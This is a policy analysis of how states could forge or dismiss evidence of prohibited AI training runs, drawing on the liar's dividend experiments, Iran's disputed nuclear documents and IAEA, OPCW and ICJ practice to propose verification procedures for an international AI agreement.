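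Better protection for AI projects could make mistakes more harmful. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks (2025). A state would then have fewer limited ways to respond to uncertain evidence.

A capable third party, C, could supply most of the evidence that would alarm A, including documents, images, planted weights and a genuine training transcript attributed to the wrong owner. It might also supply a valid chip signature made with a stolen key. It would be much harder for C to supply records that A's own agencies had collected before the accusation, or samples that inspectors had chosen and taken themselves. Before any strike, A should require several pieces of evidence that C could not have produced or influenced.

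Governments often receive such material from other governments. A foreign service supplied the first reports of the Niger uranium deal, and officials from an unnamed country leaked the 2012 Iranian diagram. A should tell the investigating body, at least in confidence, who supplied its file. Investigators can then ask what the supplier would gain from a conflict and whether A's other sources got their information from the same place.

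*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further than most, arguing that powerful AI will make confident attribution impossible. The hacking cases don't support a claim that strong, since investigators eventually exposed both deceptions. But AI could make forgeries more consistent, and exposing a forgery after a missile strike would do little to help the state that was hit.

A could reduce the risk by deciding in advance how it will respond to different kinds of evidence. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues recommend strong retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States prepare a detailed, largely classified policy for responding to attacks on its AI industry, with a shorter and vaguer public version. The same split would suit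 accusations of prohibited training, because forgers would know what to produce if A published exactly which documents would trigger a strike.

The public version could still commit A to showing B its evidence before acting, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that the United States proposed to China in September. B's denial would prove little, but B might recognize a stolen file or have records of where the chips named in the evidence had been.

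## Accused states that dismiss genuine evidence as fake

A guilty state can also say that someone has framed it, and the more forgeries come to light, the easier that is to believe. The evidence on how well this works comes from survey experiments and reports of diplomatic disputes. The experiments are good evidence of how the public reacts when someone calls true information fake. The disputes show how governments and inspectors responded to a claim of forgery, but there are few, and the two sides in the most important one still disagree about the facts.

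### The liar's dividend

Once people know that AI can make or alter video and audio convincingly, a person caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake and has a better chance of being believed. In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend and pointed out that it grows as the public learns more about the danger of fakes.

They also described a riskier lie, in which the accused produces doctored evidence that seems to contradict the accusation. A state conducting a prohibited training run might publish false logs showing that its chips were idle. Investigators could check those logs the same way they would check an accuser's.

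Calling evidence fake is most likely to help a guilty state when forgery is plausible, the audience is unsure what to believe, and checking is slow or secret. A dispute over AI training could easily meet all three conditions. Checking trade records could take months, and the accuser might refuse to release its original satellite images.

A guilty state could gain a lot when investigators expose a forgery aimed at some other state. In the earlier example, a leaked file left state A 60 percent sure of B's guilt. If investigators had just exposed such a forgery, A might raise its initial estimate of the chance that someone is framing B from 2 to 10 percent. The same file would then leave A only 29 percent sure that B was guilty.

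A is right to be more cautious if the exposed forgery shows that such forgeries are more common than it had thought. But a guilty B benefits from that caution without doing anything. After the Niger uranium letters were exposed as forgeries, anyone who doubted a later claim about a secret weapons program could cite them as a famous precedent.

A forgery in the same batch as genuine documents would help B even more. Chesney and Citron cite a warning from Harvard's Belfer Center that an adversary could steal real documents and release them alongside forged ones. Many people would dismiss the whole batch once somebody exposed the forgeries. A guilty state might therefore add a crude forgery to a genuine leak about itself. Investigators should judge each item separately.

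### Five experiments on American voters

The most direct evidence for the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five online survey experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a report of a real politician making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. According to the *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*, the politicians were Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James and Todd Akin, two Democrats and two Republicans. The researchers chose people who were no longer in office or running for it so that the study wouldn't affect real elections.

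In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark while others read a transcript. The other three used only text. Some participants then saw a reply that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. In one version, which the researchers called informational uncertainty, the politician said that the story was false and misleading and played on how hard it has become to know what is true. In the other, which they called oppositional rallying, the politician blamed opponents and appealed to supporters. When participants had watched the video, the politician claimed that it was a deepfake.

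Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate money. They also said whether they believed the story and whether they trusted the media. The table shows the difference in overall support, in standard deviations, between each group and people who saw no reply. Political psychologists regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

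| Reply | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Text, four experiments combined | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read the story and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw either false claim. Support rose even among people who favored the opposing party.

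The November 2022 experiment repeated the first exactly and confirmed its result for text. It also produced the only clear gain from dismissing video evidence. Chesney and Citron's argument implies that this gain should grow with awareness of deepfakes, and the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. But the experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and on a different survey platform, so Schiff and colleagues could not say which change mattered.

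Part of the difference between text and video might come from the wording of the replies. The politician had to claim that a video was a deepfake, but only had to deny a story reported in text.

The fifth experiment asked directly whether the politician had made the remark. Among people who saw no reply, 44 percent believed so, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a false claim. Earlier experiments had used a vaguer question and found no clear effect on belief. Some people may therefore have become more supportive of the politician without changing their minds about the facts.

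Calling a story misinformation may not work much better than an ordinary denial. In a separate experiment, it won more support than an apology did, by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over a simple denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Fact-checking may help. When a fact-check rejected the politician's claim, the gain in support disappeared, though the gain in that experiment was only 0.08.

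These experiments probably show the liar's dividend under favorable conditions, because participants saw the reply almost immediately after the story. In a real scandal, the public may hear the accusation for days before the denial, and the fact-check may arrive much later.

### From voters to governments

None of the participants had to decide whether to inspect a data center or impose sanctions. Governments that judge compliance have their own intelligence and experts, and they can ask for original files. They also have interests in the outcome and may already have decided which side they want to believe. No experiment appears to have repeated the test with officials or inspectors, so the effect can't be assumed to be the same size for them as for voters.

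Chesney and Citron thought that the most capable governments had intelligence agencies well placed to judge possible fakes, but that not every state had such agencies. A guilty state may succeed without fooling the accuser's experts if it gives undecided governments a reason to vote against sanctions, or persuades voters in the accusing country that their government is lying again.

The experiments don't show that a state could deny invoices and compute logs more easily than satellite images. Participants compared a transcript with a clip of somebody speaking, which is very different from comparing a spreadsheet with an overhead photograph of cooling units. Most people can't judge either the spreadsheet or the photograph without an expert.

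More recent evidence shows how a claim of AI fakery can fail. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a tweet by Ardol, a Sudanese public figure who had called a damaging recording AI-made. He argued that AI could now imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. Most people who replied rejected his claim. They thought the recording's inside jokes and local jargon were beyond AI's abilities, and many cited Ardol's reputation or told him to stand by his words. People who reply to a politician's tweet are not a representative sample, and the argument about jargon will weaken as AI improves, though Ardol's reputation would still count against him.

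Venezuela's government made a similar claim in September 2025 about footage of an American strike on a boat. President Trump had posted the footage and said that the boat was carrying drugs from Venezuela and that the strike had killed 11 people. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said that the video appeared to be AI-made, citing an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot. Reuters checked the footage with a manipulation detector and found no sign of tampering, but said that verification was still under way. Within about ten days, Venezuela's interior minister was accusing the United States of having killed the 11 people, which implied that the strike had happened.

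A chatbot's opinion is poor evidence that a video is fake, and Ñáñez offered little else. Even once confirmed as genuine, the video could not settle the more important dispute over what the boat was carrying and who was on board. Venezuela would have done better to challenge the claims about the cargo and the people from the start. Likewise, a state accused over a genuine photograph of a data center may have a good explanation of what the building is for, and calling the photograph fake would make that explanation less credible.

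### Iran's disputed documents

The longest dispute of this kind concerns Iran's alleged work on nuclear weapons. In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of documents that a member state had supplied. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. The documents covered a uranium-processing project, tests of high explosives, and changes to the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload.

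The IAEA showed Iran some of this material between February and May 2008 and asked for explanations. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed that some of the people, places and organizations in the documents were real, but said the documents were forged and the data fabricated. The assessment focused on flaws in the documents' form and format.

In 2011 the IAEA judged the information it held to be "overall, credible", partly because the documents were technically complex, referred to one another, and included the kind of everyday letters that a working program would generate. More than ten member states had also supplied information, including financial and travel records. The IAEA had added satellite images, published papers and interviews with people who had been involved, and it found that all this was consistent on the technical details, the people and the dates.

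These reasons vary in strength. A careful forger could produce consistent documents, and the more than ten states that supplied information may not be independent sources, because intelligence agencies share reports. The inspectors' own work is harder to dismiss. They confirmed that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, using three separate routes that included meeting him. He was officially there to help make tiny diamonds using explosives. His presence supports the account of explosives work but doesn't prove that any particular page is genuine.

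Iran's record was also a reasonable basis for suspicion. The IAEA said that Iran's answers had often been incomplete, slow and sometimes contradictory, and that Iran had repeatedly been late to acknowledge nuclear facilities. But judging by the formal model of false flags, a bad record makes a state an attractive target for a forger.

The journalist Gareth Porter argued that the IAEA should have required the governments that supplied the documents to show that they were authentic. Instead, he wrote, Olli Heinonen, the agency's head of inspections, had demanded that Iran prove them false. *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009), an IPS report published by Common Dreams, alleged that the agency had done little to test the documents and had not disclosed evidence from Iran that they were fabricated.

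The IAEA said in 2011 that it had met several times with the state that supplied the evidence, asked what forensic tests it had carried out, and sought more information about its sources. The IAEA did not publish the answers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had resolved the inspectors' doubts or only eased them.

Doubters also pointed out that the missile drawings showed an older nose cone, which Iran was replacing around that time. A forger could have made that mistake, but so could an Iranian team working from an old design. Another document, in Farsi, described a four-year plan to make a component that starts a nuclear chain reaction. Robert Kelley, the former inspector, said that ElBaradei doubted the document because it had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings, according to Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery*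 (2014).

The evidence of later work was also weaker. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011) reported that only one unnamed state had supplied the information that Iran tried to make that component after 2004, and that two had supplied the claims about computer modeling in 2008 and 2009. The IAEA said it knew less about Iran's activities after 2003 than about its earlier ones. A verdict of "overall, credible" can hide such differences, so a future inspectorate should rate each allegation as well as the whole file.

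In January 2018 Israeli agents removed a large archive from a warehouse in Tehran. That April Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented parts of it on television, saying Israel had 55,000 pages and a similar number of computer files. Iran dismissed the material as fake, while American officials said it was authentic. Israel let some foreign journalists and researchers see selected documents and shared material with the IAEA.

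The archive made Iran's claim of forgery harder to believe, since somebody would have had to forge a huge number of consistent papers. But people who suspected Israel of forging the earlier documents had no reason to trust a second collection from Israel, and the visitors could examine only what their hosts chose to show them.

Physical samples provided evidence that did not depend on those hosts. In September 2018 Netanyahu named another site in Tehran, Turquzabad, as a secret nuclear warehouse. IAEA inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, though Iran had never declared any nuclear material at the site. Iran could call a document fake much more easily than particles the inspectors had collected themselves. The samples showed that Iran had to explain the uranium, but they couldn't authenticate the archive.

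### What an accuser can't reveal

The best proof that evidence is genuine is often the information the accuser most wants to keep secret, because it would reveal the source. An intercepted message is more convincing if the accuser says which line it tapped, but the accused state will then stop using that line. If only four people had access to a leaked compute log, publishing it in full could identify the one who copied it.

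*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for individuals, in which someone whose genuine recording is called a deepfake may have to hand over raw sensor data or location records to prove it is real. A government can refuse to release such data, and its refusal would be only weak evidence of forgery.

In the Iranian case, secrecy limited what even the inspectors could see. The IAEA wrote that it had been able to directly examine only some of one set of information from member states. It also said that, as of May 2008, it could not show Iran how the uranium project was connected to the missile project. It saw documents establishing the connection only later, so it could not yet put this central part of the case to Iran when Iran was writing its 117-page reply.

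An accuser can reduce the problem before a dispute by collecting some evidence that reveals little about its spies, such as commercial satellite images, trade records and grid data. If it finds a suspicious site through a secret source, it can buy an image of the site from a commercial operator and present that. The public evidence will usually be weaker, but other governments can check it.

Digital signatures would help with some records and make others easier to deny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a calculation about recordings. Suppose that a share g of all the recordings in circulation is genuine, that a share s of the genuine ones carry signatures, and that forgers can't sign theirs. Then:

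chance that an unsigned recording is genuine = g(1 − s) ÷ [g(1 − s) + (1 − g)]

The liar's dividend on a genuine unsigned recording is the chance that an unsigned recording is fake. If 90 percent of recordings are genuine and none are signed, the dividend is 10 percent. If 90 percent of the genuine recordings are signed and the fakes are not, it rises to 53 percent, because fewer genuine recordings remain among the unsigned ones.

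An AI agreement could also make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. If declared data centers routinely signed their logs, people would trust signed logs more, although someone with a stolen key could still forge one. But an employee who photographed a screen in a secret data center would have no signature to offer, and the accused state would cite that as a reason to doubt the photograph. Inspectors should therefore decide in advance to give little weight to a missing signature when the state never declared the alleged site.

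### What a denial should contain

Investigators learn almost nothing from bare denials, because guilty and innocent states both issue them. A denial is informative when it includes something that an innocent state could easily provide and a guilty one could not.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) proposes rules for a similar problem at the International Criminal Court. Dashti notes that a claim of AI fakery can be useful even if it fails, because it can delay a case and force the other side into costly expert disputes. Under the proposed rules, the party presenting a digital item would first have to show where it came from. The other party would then have to give a reason to doubt that particular item, beyond the general fact that AI can make fakes. Only then would the judges order a closer review, proportionate to the stakes.

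The objector would not have to prove that the item was fake. The court's statute protects defendants from having to prove their innocence, and Dashti wants the threshold to be low enough for a party without its own laboratory to meet. The court has not yet ruled on an objection of this kind.

A similar rule would suit an AI agreement, but inspectors could reasonably ask a state for more than a court could ask of a defendant. A state that has signed such an agreement has probably promised to account for its chips. The table lists what a serious denial might include.

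| Evidence the state calls fake | What it should say or provide |
|---|---|
| Purchase record | Which entry is false, and permission for the named banks and suppliers to answer questions |
| Satellite image | What stood at the site on that date, with another operator's image or a visit |
| Chip telemetry or signed report | Where the named chips were, and the logs for the same hours |
| Training transcript | What its chips were doing instead, with records it committed to earlier |
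| Model weights found on a server | Who had access to the server, and a copy of its storage |

Iran's 2008 reply partly met this standard. Iran addressed particular documents and conceded that some of their contents were accurate, which a state hoping only to spread confusion might not have done. But pointing out defects in form and format could not answer the technical allegations. Iran said it had developed fast detonators like those in the documents for civil and conventional military purposes, and gave the IAEA a conference paper about them, but did not explain what it needed them for.

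Some objections are too vague to investigate. *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, an apparently Iranian text from Iran Watch, asserts that most scholars believed the documents behind the 2011 report were forged, but that passage names none of them. The text also claims that two numbered paragraphs of the report repeat an American intelligence assessment. Investigators could check that, and if it were true, the report and the assessment should not count as separate evidence. Investigators should look for checkable claims like this one even in propaganda.

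An innocent state may be unable to give a good reason for rejecting the evidence. It might have no record of a chip that smugglers brought in, or the alleged site might be a military laboratory that it can't open to inspectors. Inspectors could let the state answer confidentially, but they should not treat a reply with little detail as an admission.

An agreement restricting AI training should allow for confusion within an accused government. A foreign ministry may deny everything within an hour, before anyone has asked the people who run the data center, and then have to correct itself. The agreement could give the accused state a few days to reply and ask for one official written answer. If the state later changed that answer, it would have to say what it had learned since.

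## How an international body could test disputed evidence

Once an accuser has published its evidence and the accused state has responded, a neutral party has to judge between them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, already do similar work. Their rules and past cases show what states have been willing to accept from inspectors. Comparable arrangements for AI have only been proposed.

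### How inspectors treat information from governments

The IAEA sorts its information into three streams (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*): what a state reports about itself, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news reports and whatever governments volunteer about one another. Analysts compare the streams and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. They therefore check an accusation against other records.

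This worked well in the early stages of the dispute with North Korea. In 1992 the IAEA's own samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images then showed two sites that might hold the missing waste. The agency asked for a special inspection in February 1993, and North Korea refused. North Korea could not plausibly claim that the American images had created the suspicion, because the inspectors had found the discrepancy themselves.

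Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states, its board can report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material was diverted, even if the board has not found that any was. That rule makes sense for catching cheats, but in an AI dispute a similar rule would be harsh on a state whose records a saboteur had destroyed.

The OPCW has often investigated what happened separately from who did it. Its fact-finding mission in Syria had no mandate to attribute responsibility, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), a research organization. In 2018 member states gave the OPCW the power to name perpetrators in Syria, and its new team adopted the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe".

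The Syrian investigations also had to use evidence that inspectors hadn't collected. The mission could not safely visit the town of Khan Shaykhun after an attack there in April 2017, so it tested samples that other people had taken. Syria's government, which denied responsibility, also handed over samples. Both sets contained the nerve agent sarin, and a forger working for one side would have struggled to arrange that match.

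### What the International Court of Justice requires

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has demanded much stronger proof of grave charges. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines, relying on a former Yugoslav officer who repeated what others had told him. In 1949 the court ruled that such a grave charge required more certainty than this evidence provided.

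In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships, because Albania watched the channel so closely that nobody could have laid them without its knowledge. The court let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. An accuser shut out of a foreign data center would need similar latitude.

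In its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. Bosnia had filed the case in 1993. A court that takes 14 years can't decide in time whether to stop a training run, though it could rule on compensation afterwards.

### What proposed AI agreements would do

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself,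 compared with ten days for an explanation under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The accuser could request a challenge inspection if the explanation didn't satisfy it. The council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a visit to its own data centers. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accuser and the accused can't vote. This rule would suit an AI agreement better, because a veto mainly helps a guilty state, and an innocent state that vetoed an inspection to protect a military laboratory would look guilty.

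MIRI's draft sets a lower bar for an attack than for a visit. Any member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if there were "credible evidence" that its owner was pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but the article on such attacks does not require it to publish the evidence. The council would review the attack only afterwards, so its review could not prevent an attack on a state that somebody had framed.

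Scher and colleagues want attacks to be a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council except in emergencies. They also argue that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and that explicit rules may prevent some misuse. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason for one government to judge the evidence alone.

| Decision | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Inspect a suspected chemical weapons site | A request that the council doesn't reject as frivolous, abusive or out of scope |
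| Report a state to the Security Council over nuclear material | Inspectors can't verify that no diversion took place |
| Name a perpetrator of a chemical attack in Syria | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Hold a state responsible for genocide | Fully conclusive evidence |
| Attack an AI project under MIRI's draft | Credible evidence, as the attacker judges it |

MIRI's draft would also have its technical body pass all the information it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If China were accused, it would see all the evidence against it that the body held, which it would need to rebut a false accusation. But an accuser with an informant inside China might withhold its best evidence to protect the informant.

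Baker and colleagues suggest how inspectors could respond to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification. Inspectors could then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for example by interviewing more of its staff or re-running more of its work. If that didn't settle the matter, they could use more intrusive checks, which would begin with the accused state's own employees examining its declarations and might end with outsiders reading its code. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off its chips while they investigated.

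Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties, so that a state can't hide a serious violation among several ambiguous ones. A forger could exploit this by producing a series of ambiguous files, each of which led to another small penalty for the accused state. An agreement could prevent that by reserving partial penalties for anomalies that inspectors had found or confirmed themselves.

Showing that something exists is usually much easier than showing that it doesn't, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*. This makes it hard for an accused state to clear itself, so the investigating body should be able to conclude that an accusation is "not established" without requiring the accused to prove its innocence.

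### Six steps for a disputed file

None of these proposals includes a procedure for examining a disputed file item by item. The table gives one possible sequence, using the tests from earlier sections. The time limits for replies and inspection notices come from the chemical weapons treaty and MIRI's draft, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
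| Obtain the originals | Hours to weeks | The accuser and whoever supplied its file |
| Ask who could have made each item | One or two days | The accuser, for the names of everyone who handled it |
| Compare the items with records held by others | Days to months | Banks, chip makers, utilities, customs offices, satellite operators |
| Run the physical sums | Hours | Nobody's, if the file gives a site, a period and an amount of computation |
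| Let the accused answer with its own records | 5 to 10 days | The accused state |
| Inspect | 12 to 24 hours' notice, then days or weeks | The accused state, for the site, hardware and staff |

The steps can overlap. Investigators should send requests to banks and customs offices on the first day, because the answers will probably take longest, and can do the physical calculations while they wait. The whole sequence might take three weeks if everyone cooperates, but one reluctant customs office could stretch it to months.

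Getting the originals can cause the first delay, as it did with the Niger letters. If an accuser won't release an original, investigators should give the item no weight but shouldn't call it a forgery.

Investigators should then list everyone who could have made each item, including the accuser, its allies, and factions inside the accused state. They need this list before the test results arrive, because it determines how much weight to give several matching items together.

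When investigators ask an outside company for records, they should request a whole month or quarter, not only the disputed entry. That makes it harder for a dishonest employee to work out which entry matters and alter it.

Dated copies of public information could also help investigators check whether a forger copied details from a published article. The IAEA keeps a database of news, scientific papers, social media posts and other open sources, which it refreshes twice a day. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar one for AI without any government's permission.

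The accused state should see the evidence before it answers, apart from details that would identify an informant. On the day of the accusation, it should also submit hashes of its logs.

Inspection comes last because it needs the most access, though it doesn't depend on new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Short notice works well for hardware because it is heavy. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so removing 10,000 chips would mean moving more than 160 tonnes. MIRI's draft would let officials search vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before access. Short notice is much less useful for digital records, which someone can delete in minutes.

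Finding an item where the accuser said it would be is weak confirmation, because someone who planted it would also know the location. Inspectors should also look for evidence the accuser didn't mention, such as worn-out parts, old job schedules or staff who remember the work. The accused state's staff should accompany the inspectors to guard against planting by the inspectors themselves, and each side should get a sealed copy of any data storage the inspectors take.

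### Combining several items

A file may contain several items that each make guilt somewhat more likely. Investigators can combine them by multiplying odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each independent item

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to turn up if the state is guilty than if it is innocent. Suppose the odds of guilt before the accusation are 1 to 50, and the accuser presents an invoice, a satellite image and a compute log, each five times more likely to turn up if the state is guilty. If the three items are independent, their combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the odds become 125 to 50, or 2.5 to 1, which is a 71 percent chance of guilt.

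Suppose that one intelligence service could have forged the invoice, the image and the log. A forger who made the invoice would probably make the other two as well, so they add almost nothing. The three then count as one item with a ratio of 5, and the odds of guilt are only 1 to 10, or about 9 percent.

Investigators usually can't be sure whether a forger was at work. Suppose each of three items of evidence turns up in half of guilty cases and, through honest error, in a tenth of innocent ones. If the items turn up independently, all three would appear in 12.5 percent of guilty cases and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that an innocent state is being framed by someone who would supply all three items. They would then appear in about 1.1 percent of innocent cases, 11 times as often as before. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 50 before the evidence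 arrived, finding all three items would raise them to only about 1 to 4, instead of 2.5 to 1. Even a small chance of a common forger can therefore make agreement between the items much weaker evidence of guilt.

The International Court of Justice applied a similar principle in 1986, when it decided Nicaragua's case against the United States. It warned that widespread reports may all come from one source, and are then worth no more than that source. In a 2005 judgment on Uganda's conduct in the Congo, it said it would treat with caution both evidence from a single source and evidence prepared specially for the case.

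Evidence the suspected forger couldn't have produced changes the odds of guilt much more. Suppose inspectors visit the site and find thousands of undeclared chips that had evidently been running for months, a finding 20 times more likely if the state is guilty than if it is innocent. The odds rise from 1:10 to 2:1. If they find nothing, as they would in 20 percent of guilty cases and 95 percent of innocent ones, the odds fall to about 1:48, close to where they started.

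Before seeing any evidence, governments will disagree about how likely it is that the accused state is running prohibited training. The table shows what the same three items of evidence would mean to governments with different initial estimates.

| Odds of guilt before the file | If the three items are independent | If one forger could have made all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 25 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
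| 1 to 50 | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 to 200 | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 40 |

An investigating body could avoid some of this argument by publishing the likelihood ratios and its reasons for treating pieces of evidence as independent or not. Each government could then apply its own starting odds. The ratios would still be judgments, so publishing a range for each would be more honest than publishing a single number.

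### Lawful secrets

An innocent state may refuse an inspection to protect its secrets, so a refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. His fear had some basis, since American officials told reporters in 1999 that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on the UN inspection teams.

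The chemical weapons treaty lets the inspected state protect sensitive installations and offer other ways to show that it has complied. In an AI dispute, software could examine the disputed records and report only whether they showed a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that even a few kilobytes of output might leak a valuable algorithm, so a yes-or-no answer is safest.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests running that software in a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. It also mentions confidential computing, the protected processing that newer chips offer, but doubts that this would be secure against every state. The neutral data center looks safer, although the parties would have to build it before a dispute began. Neither option would hide a site's location and layout from inspectors who had to visit it.

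### Baseless challenges

An accuser could use repeated inspections to disrupt a rival's data centers or learn about them. The chemical weapons treaty requires states to avoid unfounded requests. After each inspection, the treaty's council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request inspections, and it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs. MIRI's draft limits inspections to 20 a year in each country and lets both the accuser and the accused approve the inspectors.

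If the number of visits is limited, a guilty state's ally could use up the allowance by requesting visits to harmless sites, though the council would have to approve them.

These safeguards are largely untested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have feared that a failed challenge would embarrass them. Heavy penalties for mistaken accusations would make governments more reluctant to request inspections, and would punish those that a third party had deceived. An AI agreement should charge the accuser only if it knew the evidence was false, hid doubts about it, or withheld originals without a good reason.

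### Runs that won't wait

Some training runs could finish before investigators completed their inquiry. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft, a hall of 10,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. The accused state would then have eight hours left to acknowledge the complaint. The 90-day run in the earlier example would leave time for a three-week inquiry if someone reported it early enough.

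The precautionary pause that Baker and colleagues propose would give investigators time without destroying anything, but they warn that it could be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for two weeks. A forger who wanted to hurt a competitor might consider that loss a success even if investigators later showed that the evidence was fake.

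An agreement could make this tactic less attractive by ending each pause after a fixed number of days unless the investigating body renewed it. The agreement could also require the accuser to switch off an equal number of its own chips. That would discourage false accusations by a rival, but not by a third party with no chips to switch off.

A pause also cannot stop a run at a hidden site, because nobody knows which chips to switch off. If the accuser can name the location, inspectors should visit it before examining the evidence, since a mistaken visit does little harm. Under rules like those for chemical weapons, they could arrive within a day or so.
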